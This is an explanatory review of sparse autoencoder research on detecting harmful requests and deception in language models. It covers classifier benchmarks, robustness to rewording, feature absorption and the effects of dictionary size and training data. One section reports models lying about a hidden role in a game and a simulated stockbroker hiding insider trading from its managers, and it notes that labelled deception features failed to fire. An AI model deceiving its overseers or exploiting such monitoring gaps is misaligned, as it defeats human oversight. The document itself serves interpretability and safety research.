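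In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE classifiers on many kinds of datasets, mostly unrelated to safety, under difficult conditions where they expected features to help. SAE classifiers did best on some datasets, but adding them to a pool of other methods brought no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers describe being repeatedly fooled by promising results that disappeared once they found a strong alternative to compare with. These findings are a reason for caution about the 0.96 against 0.90 result on translated prompts, which comes from one dataset in a preliminary note.

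### The same request in different packaging

A detector should give the same answer when a request is reworded. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with 900 harmful and 900 benign prompts from WildGuardMix, a public dataset for training content filters. For each of two models, they trained a classifier on the model's features using 1,200 of the prompts, then set its alarm threshold to allow at most 5% false alarms on another 300. They tested the classifiers, without further changes, on the remaining 300 prompts, both as written and in altered versions.

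| | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Features used by the classifier | 415 | 862 |
| AUROC on unaltered prompts | 0.941 | 0.919 |
| Harmful prompts missed | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Benign prompts flagged | 7.3% | 6.0% |
| Decisions that changed in altered versions | 4.2–8.0% | 5.5–9.5% |

The classifiers missed between a quarter and a third of the harmful prompts, even though their AUROC scores look respectable. If 1 prompt in 1,000 were harmful, only about 1% of either classifier's alarms would be correct. Although training penalised extra features, the classifiers still kept hundreds of features, which suggests that information about harm is spread widely over these dictionaries.

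The alterations were mild. Some put an unrelated sentence before the prompt, such as a remark about an office window, or wrapped the prompt in a label like "Prompt:". Others changed the punctuation or replaced a word. To measure the effect on features in general, Mei and Ma ran 1,000 everyday prompts through 27 public SAEs and compared the features active on the same word before and after each alteration. With an added sentence or wrapper, only 36–39% of the features active in either version were active in both. The overlap was 69% after punctuation changes and 78% after word replacements.

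Surprisingly, then, few of the classifiers' decisions changed. Presumably many of the features that appeared or disappeared had little weight in the classifiers, or their effects cancelled out. Mei and Ma traced most of the errors on altered prompts to a few features. For each prompt, they selected around 20 that reacted strongly and consistently to that kind of alteration. Restoring these features to their original values in the classifier's input corrected about 72% of the errors. The language model itself was left unchanged, so this result explains the classifier's errors but not the model's behavior.

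Mei and Ma also found that, in Gemma, added context and wrappers led the classifier to rate both harmful and benign prompts as more harmful than small edits did. A company that puts its own instructions around every user's message could therefore unintentionally change its detector's false-alarm rate.

### Lies that leave deception features inactive

Prompts about poison or pathogens usually contain words that reveal the subject, but a lie may not contain any words that mark it as a lie. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) adapted a party game in which players have hidden roles. A scripted transcript puts the model in the sixth round as the secret leader of the Fascists, and the other players demand to know which side it is on. If it tells the truth, it will probably lose. The game has a law against lying, but nobody enforces it. All 38 models tested lied at least once,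 although Grok 3 did so in only 2 of 10 trials.

The group then ran examples of these lies through public SAEs for Gemma 2, using features found by searching the automatic labels for words like "deception" and "dishonesty". Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive during most of the lies. They were also inactive on selected transcripts from earlier research in which a simulated stockbroker hides its insider trading from its managers. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions fired reliably.

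This result makes sense if the inactive features respond to harmful topics. "I am a Liberal" is not about deception, and an honest Liberal would say the same thing, so there is no particular reason to expect a feature that responds to stories of betrayal to fire on it. To catch the lie, a feature would have to track the mismatch between the role the model was given and the role it claims. The secrecy feature's activation is weak evidence that it detects lies, because the game is about hidden roles and the feature might well have fired whichever answer the model gave.

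Adjusting the features didn't help much either. In Llama 3.3 70B, the group tried more than a hundred features related to deception, identity and concealment. Turning a single deception feature all the way down never stopped the model from lying, whereas turning down a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie but badly damaged the model's coherence. Turning one feature, labelled "People falling for deception or trickery", all the way up could make the model lie where it otherwise wouldn't.

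I would not treat this as strong evidence about deception in general. The prompt tells the model to play ruthlessly and care only about winning, so the lie is a move in a game, and an unprompted lie might involve quite different features. DeLeeuw and colleagues ran between 2 and 30 trials per model and describe their findings as preliminary. But the findings do show that someone who searches for "deception" features and finds none active can't conclude that the model is being honest.

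The group had more success when they ignored the feature labels. They gave Llama 149 prompts that each offered an opportunity for insider trading, and compared its features when it made the trade with its features when it refused. The trades and refusals formed visibly separate clusters. However, the features that differed most had labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data", "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". These features would also distinguish a legal trade from a refusal, so the clusters may reflect whether the model traded rather than whether it did something wrong.

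### What random directions can achieve

If someone searches tens of thousands of features for the one that best separates harmful from harmless text, they will probably find something. The question is how well the search would have gone in a dictionary that had learned very little. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built such dictionaries. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with 73,728 features each, and restricted some of them in one of three ways:

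- In a frozen decoder, every feature's direction stayed at its random starting value.
- In a soft-frozen decoder, the directions could move, but only to within a fixed angle of where they began.
- In a frozen encoder, the pattern that each feature responds to stayed random, though its threshold could change.

To measure how well features match concepts, the researchers picked the single best feature for each of a range of tasks, such as recognising a person's profession or the topic of a news story. At one sparsity setting, the fully trained SAE and the one with completely random directions both scored 0.70, and the one with a frozen encoder scored 0.65. Guessing would score 0.50. The researchers conclude that a large dictionary can inflate such scores, because among so many features some will match a concept by chance.

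The headline comparisons, in which restricted SAEs score almost as well as trained ones, come largely from the soft-frozen version. For example, the scores for how well a language model's descriptions predict when a feature fires were 0.87 and 0.90. The soft-frozen version can turn each direction until its cosine similarity with the starting direction falls to 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of around 0.02, so a turn of that size can bring in a lot of learned content. The restrictions mattered more on other measures. The fully frozen decoder explained 58% of the variance in the activations, against 85% for the trained SAE, and was clearly worse at changing one fact about a city without changing others. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the features had descriptions that scored above 0.7.

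So trained SAEs learn something that random ones lack, but finding a single feature that separates two sets of prompts is poor evidence of this. None of these tasks concerned harm, but the same comparison would be easy to run on a harmful-intent dataset. I think anyone who claims to have found a harm feature by searching should run it.

A second experiment used artificial data with 3,200 known features, of which about 20 were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth, a top-k SAE, recovered 43%. The SAEs almost always recovered the most common features. If this carries over to language models, an SAE would be likely to miss a feature for something rare in the training text, such as a request for nerve agent instructions.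 Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

### Failures of the dictionary and facts about the model

A model can represent harmful requests cleanly even when no sparse autoencoder feature detects them cleanly. In the DeepMind experiment, the linear probe used the same activations and was almost never wrong, so the activations do distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, even when the harmful ones are disguised. The dictionary had no single feature that matched this distinction.

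It is harder to say why the SAE had no such feature. Smith and colleagues offer several explanations and guess that more than one is true. The dictionary might lack important directions, or it might have learned the right concepts in a distorted form, for example through absorption, where a narrower feature takes over some of a general feature's cases. These would be faults in the SAE, and the information lost in reconstruction shows that such faults account for at least part of the gap. It is also possible that "harmful intent" isn't a basic concept for the model. The model may represent many component concepts separately, and the probe may have learned to add them up. In that case, an SAE that found only the component concepts would be working correctly.

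The probe's success shows that the model's activations contain enough information to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but not that the model represents harmful requests as a single category or uses the distinction when it answers. A probe will use any combination of activations that predicts its labels, whether or not the model combines them that way.

Even less follows from the lying experiments, because there is no probe to compare with the labelled features. The model may have represented its lies in features that nobody checked, or in a part of the activation that the dictionary missed. Smith and colleagues do mention work by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, in which linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE classifiers did.

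Sam Marks, who had worked on using SAE features to remove bias from classifiers, objected to the DeepMind team's reading of their result. In an exchange he posted under their article, he argued that even a perfect SAE might not beat a linear probe at this task. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few understandable concepts, which is an interesting hypothesis but could be false however good SAEs are.

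Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind authors, replied that this experiment was not the only thing that changed his mind. Several other attempts to use SAEs had failed, and the successes seemed rather contrived to him. He would have been content if SAE classifiers had come close to the probe, but he took the size of the gap to mean that they had not found the right concepts. Nanda still sees SAEs as useful for discovering things and generating hypotheses. Marks is happy to treat them as a fancy form of clustering loosely connected to the model's mechanisms, and thinks that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate inventory of a model's concepts have reason to be disappointed.

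Another reader in the same discussion pointed out that the model may have its own concept of harmful intent, which agrees with the benchmark's in 98% of cases. An SAE that found the model's concept would score lower than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels, even though researchers would learn more about the model from it. The reader suggested testing SAEs on how well they predict the model's behavior, such as whether it is about to refuse, instead of how well they match human-written labels. This seems to me the most useful reply, because it describes an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results.

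Marks would also accept a test in which people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a classifier may use. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, do something similar, with a language model in place of the people. They worked with reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, and compared the answers that a safety dataset marked as preferred with the ones it marked as rejected. Each feature gets the score

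$$s_i=\frac{h_i^{+}-h_i^{-}}{h_i^{+}+h_i^{-}+C}$$

where $h_i^{+}$ and $h_i^{-}$ are its total activity on the preferred and rejected answers and $C$ is the average of $h^{+}+h^{-}$ over all features, which stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. A feature that is equally active on both kinds of answer scores zero, so this removes many of the mixed ones. GPT-4o then rated the top features for relevance to safety from 1 to 5, and the group kept only those with a 5. That left 32 of the 16,384 features in the dictionary.

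The top feature shows that a mixed feature can still get through. GPT-4o described it as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, and it scored 0.59. By the formula, that score means the feature was almost four times as active, or more, on the preferred answers, which are supposed to be the safe ones. A feature that tracked the promotion of harm should have scored below zero, but one that tracked harm as a topic could easily score above zero if safe answers tend to be refusals that name the harm.

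## Why sparse training splits and absorbs features

Absorption can happen even if the model represents the general and specific concepts perfectly cleanly, because the SAE's training loss is lower when the general feature is inactive on inputs that activate the specific one. Smith and colleagues suggested absorption as one reason their dictionaries had no clean feature for harmful intent.

### A worked example

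Suppose a model has a direction $\mathbf{p}$ for a dangerous substance and a direction $\mathbf{c}$ for a request to make it, where both are unit vectors and perpendicular to each other. In 90% of the inputs, someone only discusses the substance, and the activation is $\mathbf{p}$. In the other 10%, someone asks how to make it, and the activation is $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$ because the request never appears without the substance.

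Most people would want one feature for each direction. A discussion then activates one feature at strength 1, and a request activates both, for a total of 2. The average sparsity penalty, before multiplying by $\lambda$, is $0.9\times 1+0.1\times 2=1.10$.

Now replace the second direction with $(\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c})/\sqrt{2}$, which points halfway between the two. A single feature with this direction can rebuild the request at strength $\sqrt{2}$, so the average penalty falls to $0.9\times 1+0.1\times 1.414\approx 1.04$. These weights achieve it, with every bias set to zero:

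$$\mathbf{e}_1=\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{c},\quad \mathbf{d}_1=\mathbf{p},\qquad \mathbf{e}_2=\sqrt{2}\,\mathbf{c},\quad \mathbf{d}_2=\frac{\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

| | Discussion ($\mathbf{p}$) | Request ($\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$) |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of feature 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Strength of feature 2 | 0 | √2 |
| Rebuilt activation | $\mathbf{p}$ | $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$ |

Both dictionaries rebuild every input perfectly, so their losses differ only in the penalty, and the second has the lower loss for any $\lambda$ above zero. Because of the minus sign in $\mathbf{e}_1$, any evidence of a request counts against feature 1, which would otherwise detect the substance perfectly. Adding a third feature wouldn't help, because an SAE with all three directions would still minimize its loss by not using the one that represents only $\mathbf{c}$.

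Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the phenomenon and proved a version of this result. They set $\mathbf{e}_1=\mathbf{p}-\delta\mathbf{c}$ and $\mathbf{d}_2=\mathbf{c}+\delta\mathbf{p}$, and showed that the penalty falls steadily as $\delta$ rises from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). Their penalty ignores the length of $\mathbf{d}_2$, so full absorption costs 1.00 in their version instead of 1.04. Counting the length, as Templeton and colleagues do, the average penalty is

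$$0.9+0.1\left[(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}\right]$$

which also falls all the way, passing 1.06 at $\delta=0.5$. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, and every small step towards absorption lowers the loss.

Even without the penalty, training still favors merged features. If a top-k SAE can use only one feature per token, the merged dictionary reconstructs requests perfectly, while the dictionary with separate features leaves out half of each request.

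### What a danger feature would miss

Someone who inspected feature 1 would see it fire only on news reports, textbooks and safety leaflets about the substance. Its specificity is perfect, and its sensitivity is 90% over all inputs that involve the substance. But it misses every request to make the substance, the inputs that matter most to someone monitoring for danger.

Feature 2 fires on exactly those requests, but its direction contains equal parts of $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{c}$. Steering with it would push the model towards the topic as well as the request, and ablating it on a request would remove both. Ablating feature 1 on a request would change nothing, since feature 1 is already off. A researcher who saw that result could easily conclude that the model ignores danger when it answers requests.

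A classifier that reads both features can still recover the amount of $\mathbf{p}$ in any of these inputs, because it equals $s_1+s_2/\sqrt{2}$. In a real dictionary, though, many specific features might each absorb a few of the general feature's cases, and a classifier limited to 20 features could miss most of those cases.

The example assumes that the dictionary has a request feature. Whether it learns one depends on how common such requests are in its training text and how many features it has. If the requests are too rare to get their own feature, training does not push the danger feature to stop firing on them.

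It also assumes that the request always comes with the substance and that both always have the same magnitude. Chanin and colleagues relaxed these assumptions in artificial data. When the general direction varied in magnitude, the general feature still fired on inputs containing both directions, but at about 0.22 instead of 1.00, and it switched off when the magnitude dropped to 0.75. When the specific direction appeared by itself 5% of the time, the general feature fired at 0.67 on inputs with both. They call this weakened firing partial absorption. It is a reason to be careful about discarding weak activations as noise, since a danger feature could be firing faintly because a more specific feature is representing most of the danger.

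### Definitions of splitting and absorption

Bricken and colleagues had already described feature splitting in their work on the one-layer transformer, and Templeton and colleagues watched a San Francisco feature split as their dictionaries grew. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define both phenomena using sets of inputs. Let $A$ be the set of inputs on which a feature in a small dictionary fires, and let $A_1,\dots,A_r$ be the sets for $r$ features in a larger one. The feature has split if

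$$A\approx A_1\cup A_2\cup\dots\cup A_r \quad\text{and}\quad A_i\cap A_j\approx\varnothing \ \text{ for } i\neq j$$

The new features together cover the old one's cases and rarely overlap. For absorption, let $P$ be the inputs that contain a general concept, $C\subset P$ the ones that also contain a specific concept, and $A$ the inputs on which the general feature fires. Absorption occurs if some of $C$ lies outside $A$:

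$$\Pr(C\setminus A)>0$$

Taken literally, this definition counts every time the general feature fails to fire on the specific concept, whatever the cause. Chanin and colleagues count a miss as absorption only if a specific feature fires in the general one's place and supplies the missing direction. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues support this stricter definition. Across their SAEs, the measured absorption rate correlated at 0.95 with the misses that another feature picked up, but at only 0.15 with all misses.

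Splitting is often harmless. In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". Anyone who wants all the L words can find and combine the two. Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature still appears to cover the whole concept, and its exceptions seem arbitrary.

The same incentive can produce either result. Suppose that half the inputs are $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}_1$ and half are $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}_2$, so $\mathbf{p}$ never appears alone. The sparsity penalty per input would be 2 with three separate features and 1.41 with two merged ones. With the merged features, $\mathbf{p}$ would have no feature of its own and would instead be part of both. If danger appeared in a model's inputs only as part of particular subjects, such as chemicals or weapons, a sparse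 dictionary might have no general danger feature even if the model had one.

### Absorption in a real model

Chanin and colleagues tested for absorption in language models using the first letter of a word, because the right answers are known. A public dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B has a feature that seems to detect words starting with S. It doesn't fire on "short", even though the model can spell "short" and a linear probe on the same activations detects the S. A feature for the word "short" fires instead.

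The "short" feature's direction has a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as the S feature's, but the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Ablating it greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component before ablating the feature, the ablation no longer had a significant effect. This is strong evidence that information about the first letter was passing through the "short" feature.

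"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, with more in larger and sparser dictionaries. Its measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts a case only if the main features are completely inactive and one specific feature has a much larger effect than any other. The paper didn't test concepts such as danger or deception. Applying its result to a danger feature therefore relies on the argument about the loss, which requires only that a general concept regularly accompany a more specific one.

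### The price of unmixed features

The worked example trades cleaner features against a higher penalty. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, study this trade in general, using three quantities. The rate is the average number of active features, and the distortion is the average squared reconstruction error. The polysemanticity of a dictionary with $F$ features is

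$$\frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\left(1-\max_{j}\cos^2(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{v}_j)\right)$$

where $\mathbf{v}_1,\mathbf{v}_2,\dots$ are the true concept directions. A feature that lines up with one concept adds nothing to the sum, and one halfway between two concepts adds a half. For the worked example, the definitions give:

| Dictionary | Rate | Distortion | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
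| $\mathbf{p}$ and $(\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c})/\sqrt{2}$ | 1.0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| $\mathbf{p}$ only | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 |

In the two unmixed dictionaries, rate and distortion add up to 1.1, the average number of concepts per input. Mencattini and colleagues prove that the sum equals this average for every unmixed dictionary in their simplified setting, so such a dictionary can use fewer features only if its error increases. The merged dictionary's sum is below 1.1 because one feature stands for two concepts.

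Their most general theorem is that a stricter limit on polysemanticity can never reduce the rate needed for a given distortion. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since a stricter limit leaves fewer dictionaries to choose from. The more informative results concern when mixing concepts in one feature lowers the rate at the same distortion.

Imagine three concepts, poison, crime and cookery, and a dictionary with only two features, both of which can be active at once. One option is a feature for poison and a feature for cookery. Another is to replace the poison feature with a joint feature for poison and crime. The inequality that Mencattini and colleagues derive for this comparison amounts to saying that the joint feature gives less error when

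$$\Pr(\text{poison and crime})>\Pr(\text{poison without crime})$$

Sparse training favors merging the poison and crime features if more than half of the inputs about poison also involve crime. The joint feature would then fire on a toxicology article and wrongly indicate crime. Researchers call this merging "hedging", and it causes false alarms, whereas absorption causes misses.

Earlier work attributed hedging to correlation between concepts, but the inequality depends on how often they appear together. If poison and crime each appeared independently in 60% of inputs, their correlation would be zero, yet training would still favor the joint feature. If crime appeared in 1% of all inputs but 40% of those about poison, the correlation would be strong, but training would not favor the joint feature.

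Mencattini and colleagues conclude that reducing polysemanticity without worsening rate or distortion requires changing the training data, not the SAE's design. Their proofs assume that true concepts are at right angles and that each feature is a simple sum of some of them. They present the results as principles, not as predictions for particular SAEs. Still, the results make it hard to treat a mixed harm feature as evidence that the model mixes harm with something else, because the best dictionary in this setting mixes concepts that are separate by construction.

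### When feature sets overlap instead of nesting

The worked example treats a request as a special case of the substance, so every input that contains the request also contains the substance. If features followed the concepts, the general feature would fire on every input where the specific one fires. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 36 public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, using words that share prefixes. Every word that starts with "st" also starts with "s", so the true sets are nested.

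The feature chosen for each prefix was the one that fired on the fewest tokens while covering at least 70% of the words with that prefix. Among 58,104 nested pairs of prefixes, the sets of tokens the two features fired on were properly nested in only 0.8%. In 39%, both prefixes had the same feature, and in 29%, neither set contained the other.

Across the dictionaries, nearly all of the absorbing features fired on some of the same tokens as the general feature without being nested inside it, and half of their tokens didn't start with the relevant letter. In one dictionary, the feature for "s" missed 682 words that start with "s". A feature for the fragment "st" absorbed 306 of them, but it also fired on "estanding". Individual absorbing features often accounted for only about 1% of the misses.

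This makes absorption messier than the worked example suggests. A danger feature's cases might be absorbed by many features for particular chemicals, verbs and phrases, rather than by one narrow request feature, and most of these also fire on harmless text. In top-k SAEs, the general feature usually still had a positive score on the tokens it missed, but other features outranked it. A monitor that read the scores before the cutoff might therefore recover some of the missing cases, although nobody in these studies tried this for harmful text.

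Zhang and colleagues also question whether human concepts are the right standard for judging features. The feature for words starting with "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", so it seems to track something like "b near the start". The researchers count any set of inputs that a feature fires on as a concept, even if people have no word for it. On this view, a feature is mixed only relative to a chosen set of concepts. This fits the secrecy feature in Claude 3 Sonnet well, but it fits the worked example less well, because there the concepts are the model's own and the dictionary's features still differ from them.

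### Features for how concepts combine

So far we have assumed that a model represents a request for poison by adding the direction for a request to the direction for poison. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, AAAI 2026) argues that models also encode how concepts combine. "Surprise" means something different next to "birthday" than next to "diagnosis", and Claflin suggests that mixed features partly reflect these relationships.

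If that is right, some joint features are accurate because they track something the model represents. For example, when danger and a request occur together, the activation might be $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{m}$, where $\mathbf{m}$ is an extra direction that appears only for the combination. A feature that tracks this combination should have a component outside the plane spanned by $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{c}$, whereas an absorbing feature should lie in that plane.

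Claflin's experiment tests the idea less directly. It used a dictionary of 50,000 features for the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B and added a second component that improves the reconstruction by combining active features. This component uses both a weighted sum of features and products of pairs of features, which can capture effects that a sum can't. Training the dictionary and the second component together cut the reconstruction error by 41%, from 0.275 to 0.162. It also roughly halved the distortion of the model's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the real activations.

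Most of that second improvement came from the weighted sum. Alone, the sum reduced the distortion by 50.9% and the products reduced it by 8.6%. Together, they reduced it by 51.9%. Claflin acknowledges that a much larger SAE might learn some of what the weighted sum captures. The added parts contain about a third of the system's parameters, which might also explain some of the gain.

A steering test gives more direct support for combinations. Adjusting one of 7,500 combination features changed the model's preference for formal and emotional words in a way that the two separate effects couldn't explain (p = 0.027). But Claflin chose that feature because it responded most strongly to the test prompts, and such features were activated most strongly by words like "that" and by closing brackets. The evidence for this hypothesis is still modest, since it comes from one small model, and the experiments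 didn't involve safety concepts.

### Nested dictionaries as a remedy

If the loss causes absorption, changing the loss might prevent it. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the features in a fixed order and require the first few to rebuild the activation without help from the rest. The name comes from Russian nesting dolls. For dictionary sizes $m_1<m_2<\dots<m_n$, and leaving out a standard auxiliary term, the loss is

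$$\text{loss}=\sum_{m\in\{m_1,\dots,m_n\}}\left\|\mathbf{x}-\left(\mathbf{d}_0+s_1\mathbf{d}_1+\dots+s_m\mathbf{d}_m\right)\right\|^2$$

In the worked example, let the dictionary sizes be 1 and 2, with the substance feature first. If that feature doesn't fire on requests, the one-feature dictionary reconstructs nothing for them, and its squared error is 2 per request, or 0.2 on average. If the feature does fire, the error is 1 per request, or 0.1 on average. Absorption therefore adds 0.1 to the loss, which outweighs the saving of about $0.06\lambda$ unless the penalty is very heavy.

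The remedy itself introduces a little hedging. On its own, the one-feature term is smallest when the first direction tilts about six degrees from $\mathbf{p}$ towards $\mathbf{c}$, because a single feature does slightly better by covering some of both.

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data in which each specific feature appeared only alongside its general one. In an ordinary SAE, the general features stopped firing when the specific ones fired, but in the nested SAE they kept firing. They then saw the same contrast in a small model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary dictionary of 300 features, one feature fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. With 1,000 features, separate features for Lily and Sue appeared, and the general feature stopped firing on those names. A nested dictionary of 25,000 features also had the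 specific features, but the general one still fired on the names.

For a larger test, they trained nested dictionaries of 65,536 features on the middle of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with a standard design, a variant of top-k in which the number of active features can vary between tokens. With an average of 40 active features per token:

| | Nested | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
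| Features needed per letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The nested dictionaries were better at isolating a concept so that researchers could remove it without disturbing others, and most of their scores held steady or improved as the dictionaries grew. Training with five nested sizes took about 50% longer. On models trained to play chess, nested dictionaries did no better than other designs, and somewhat worse when many features were active.

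The lower reconstruction accuracy fits the trade-off Mencattini and colleagues describe. Bussmann and colleagues also gave more weight to the full dictionary's reconstruction error. In a shorter training run with this change, the model's prediction loss matched the standard design's, but absorption fell by less than it had without the extra weight.

Bussmann and colleagues measured the broader gains with a public benchmark called SAEBench, so how much to trust those gains depends on how good its measures are. Mencattini and colleagues later checked nine of the measures against their theory. A good measure of mixing should tend to get worse as the limits on rate and distortion get tighter, but none of the nine clearly did. The score for how well a language model can describe a feature moved the wrong way in 89% of comparisons between top-k dictionaries, and the absorption score was close to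 random.

That check also has a weakness, because the theory describes the best possible dictionary at each limit and real training may fall short of it. The drop from 0.49 to 0.05 is still good evidence that first-letter absorption decreased, since the score measures it directly, but it is weaker evidence that nested features are less mixed in general.

Nesting also protects a general feature only from features in later groups. Two features in the same group can absorb each other's cases without increasing the error of the smaller dictionaries. The last group in the Gemma dictionaries contains 34,816 features, more than half the total. A feature for dangerous substances would be protected from absorption by a request feature only if the concept were common enough to put its feature in an earlier group.

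Nesting doesn't make the dictionary stable either. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the method doesn't guarantee the same useful features across training runs or sparsity levels. Someone who found an intact danger feature in one nested dictionary would have to check for it again in the next.

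## What changes with dictionary size and training data

Researchers can test how much of a feature's mixing comes from the dictionary by changing the dictionary and keeping the model fixed. Templeton and colleagues did this for Claude 3 Sonnet with dictionaries of 1, 4 and 34 million features, comparing features whose directions lay close together. One San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven narrower ones in the largest.

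The two larger dictionaries also contain concepts that the smallest one lacks. Both have a group of earthquake features, but none of the nearest features in the smallest dictionary seemed related to earthquakes. Even the largest dictionary is incomplete. Claude can list all the London boroughs when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

These two changes affect harm detection differently. If a larger dictionary splits a broad feature for a dangerous subject, the smaller one already covered that subject, but more coarsely. If a dictionary has no feature for a subject, text about it activates features for neighbouring subjects, most of which also fire on harmless text.

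### How common a concept has to be

To work out which concepts get a feature, Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 names in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each name, they gave Claude a phrase containing it, took the five features that fired most strongly on the last token, and had Claude describe them. A person then judged whether any description singled out the concept. For the physicist Richard Feynman, the description "mentions of mid-20th century physicists" would fail, but adding "especially Richard Feynman" would just pass.

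They then counted how often each name appeared in text resembling the SAEs' training data. Common names almost always had features and rare ones usually didn't. The frequency at which a dictionary became more likely than not to include a concept was

$$f_{50}\approx\frac{1}{F_{\text{live}}}$$

or slightly less, where $F_{\text{live}}$ is the number of live features. A feature counts as dead if it never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. The larger dictionaries had many dead features, so they gained less from their size than their names suggest:

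| Dictionary | Dead features | Live features | A concept needs roughly one mention per |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 2% | 1.0 million | 1.0 million tokens |
| 4M | 35% | 2.7 million | 2.7 million tokens |
| 34M | 65% | 12 million | 12 million tokens |

When the researchers rescaled each dictionary's results by its number of live features, the three curves nearly coincided in a single S shape. The threshold is therefore gradual, and some concepts rarer than the threshold still get a feature.

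Suppose a recipe for a particular nerve agent appears once in a billion tokens, about 85 times rarer than the threshold for the largest dictionary. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live features to include one for this recipe. Training compute grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn each concept, as Templeton and colleagues suggest, the training data would also have to grow about 85-fold, and total compute would rise roughly 7,000-fold (85 × 85). Even if training produced the feature, it would probably count as dead under the usual check, because it would have only about a 1% chance of firing in a sample of 10 million tokens.

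A dictionary can still represent a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large non-capital cities and one for places in New York state would together identify New York City. Similarly, features for toxic chemicals and for laboratory procedures might together represent the nerve agent recipe, although both would also fire on much harmless chemistry. Someone who studied the 34-million-feature dictionary would conclude that this harm is mixed with ordinary meaning, but a billion-feature dictionary of the same model might have a feature for the recipe alone.

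The rule is based on concepts that people can name in one word. Even for these, word counts contain errors, because a count of "lead" the metal also includes the verb. A request for help with a poisoning can be worded in thousands of ways, so its frequency is much harder to count. The rule is therefore better for rough estimates of harm features than for precise predictions.

### Changing the text instead of the size

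Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether a concept's chance of getting a feature depends on its frequency in the SAE's training text or in the model's, because the two were very similar. If the SAE's text is what matters, researchers could raise the nerve agent recipe's frequency in that text from 1 mention per billion tokens to about 85, the threshold for the 34-million-feature dictionary. This would take far less compute than training a dictionary with a billion features.

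In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) varied the training data and kept the dictionary size fixed. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on the middle layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a very small chat model. Each learned from 400 million tokens, one from The Pile, which is mostly web text, and the other from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. All other settings were the same, and they put both kinds of text into the model's chat format.

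The team tested how well each dictionary represented the model's refusal direction, which is the average activation at the end of harmful instructions minus the average at the end of harmless ones. Computing this direction requires no dictionary, so the team could compare each dictionary against something already known to be in the model. Thirty-two features from the web-text dictionary approximated the direction no better than a single feature from the chat dictionary.

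The chat dictionary has a feature that fires on the formatting tokens at the end of a harmful request, just before the model refuses. The closest feature in the web-text dictionary often fires on or near words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", wherever they appear in the instruction. So the same layer of the same model yielded something like a harmful-request feature when the dictionary was trained on chat data, and a harm-topic feature when it was trained on web text. The team attributes this to web text often mentioning harm but seldom containing harmful instructions, so a small dictionary gains little by devoting a feature to them.

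Standard quality scores reflected this only slightly. On chat text, the chat dictionary explained 81% of the variance in the activations and the web-text dictionary explained 75%.

The team also trained dictionaries on the base version of Qwen, before its chat training. A dictionary trained on the base model with chat text reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with web text. This suggests that the SAE's training text matters a great deal, even when the activations come from a less suitable model. However, the team trained only one dictionary per condition on one tiny model, and Kissane and colleagues left open whether a much wider web-text dictionary would have caught up. In the Google DeepMind experiment, training on chat data closed only part of the gap to the linear probe.

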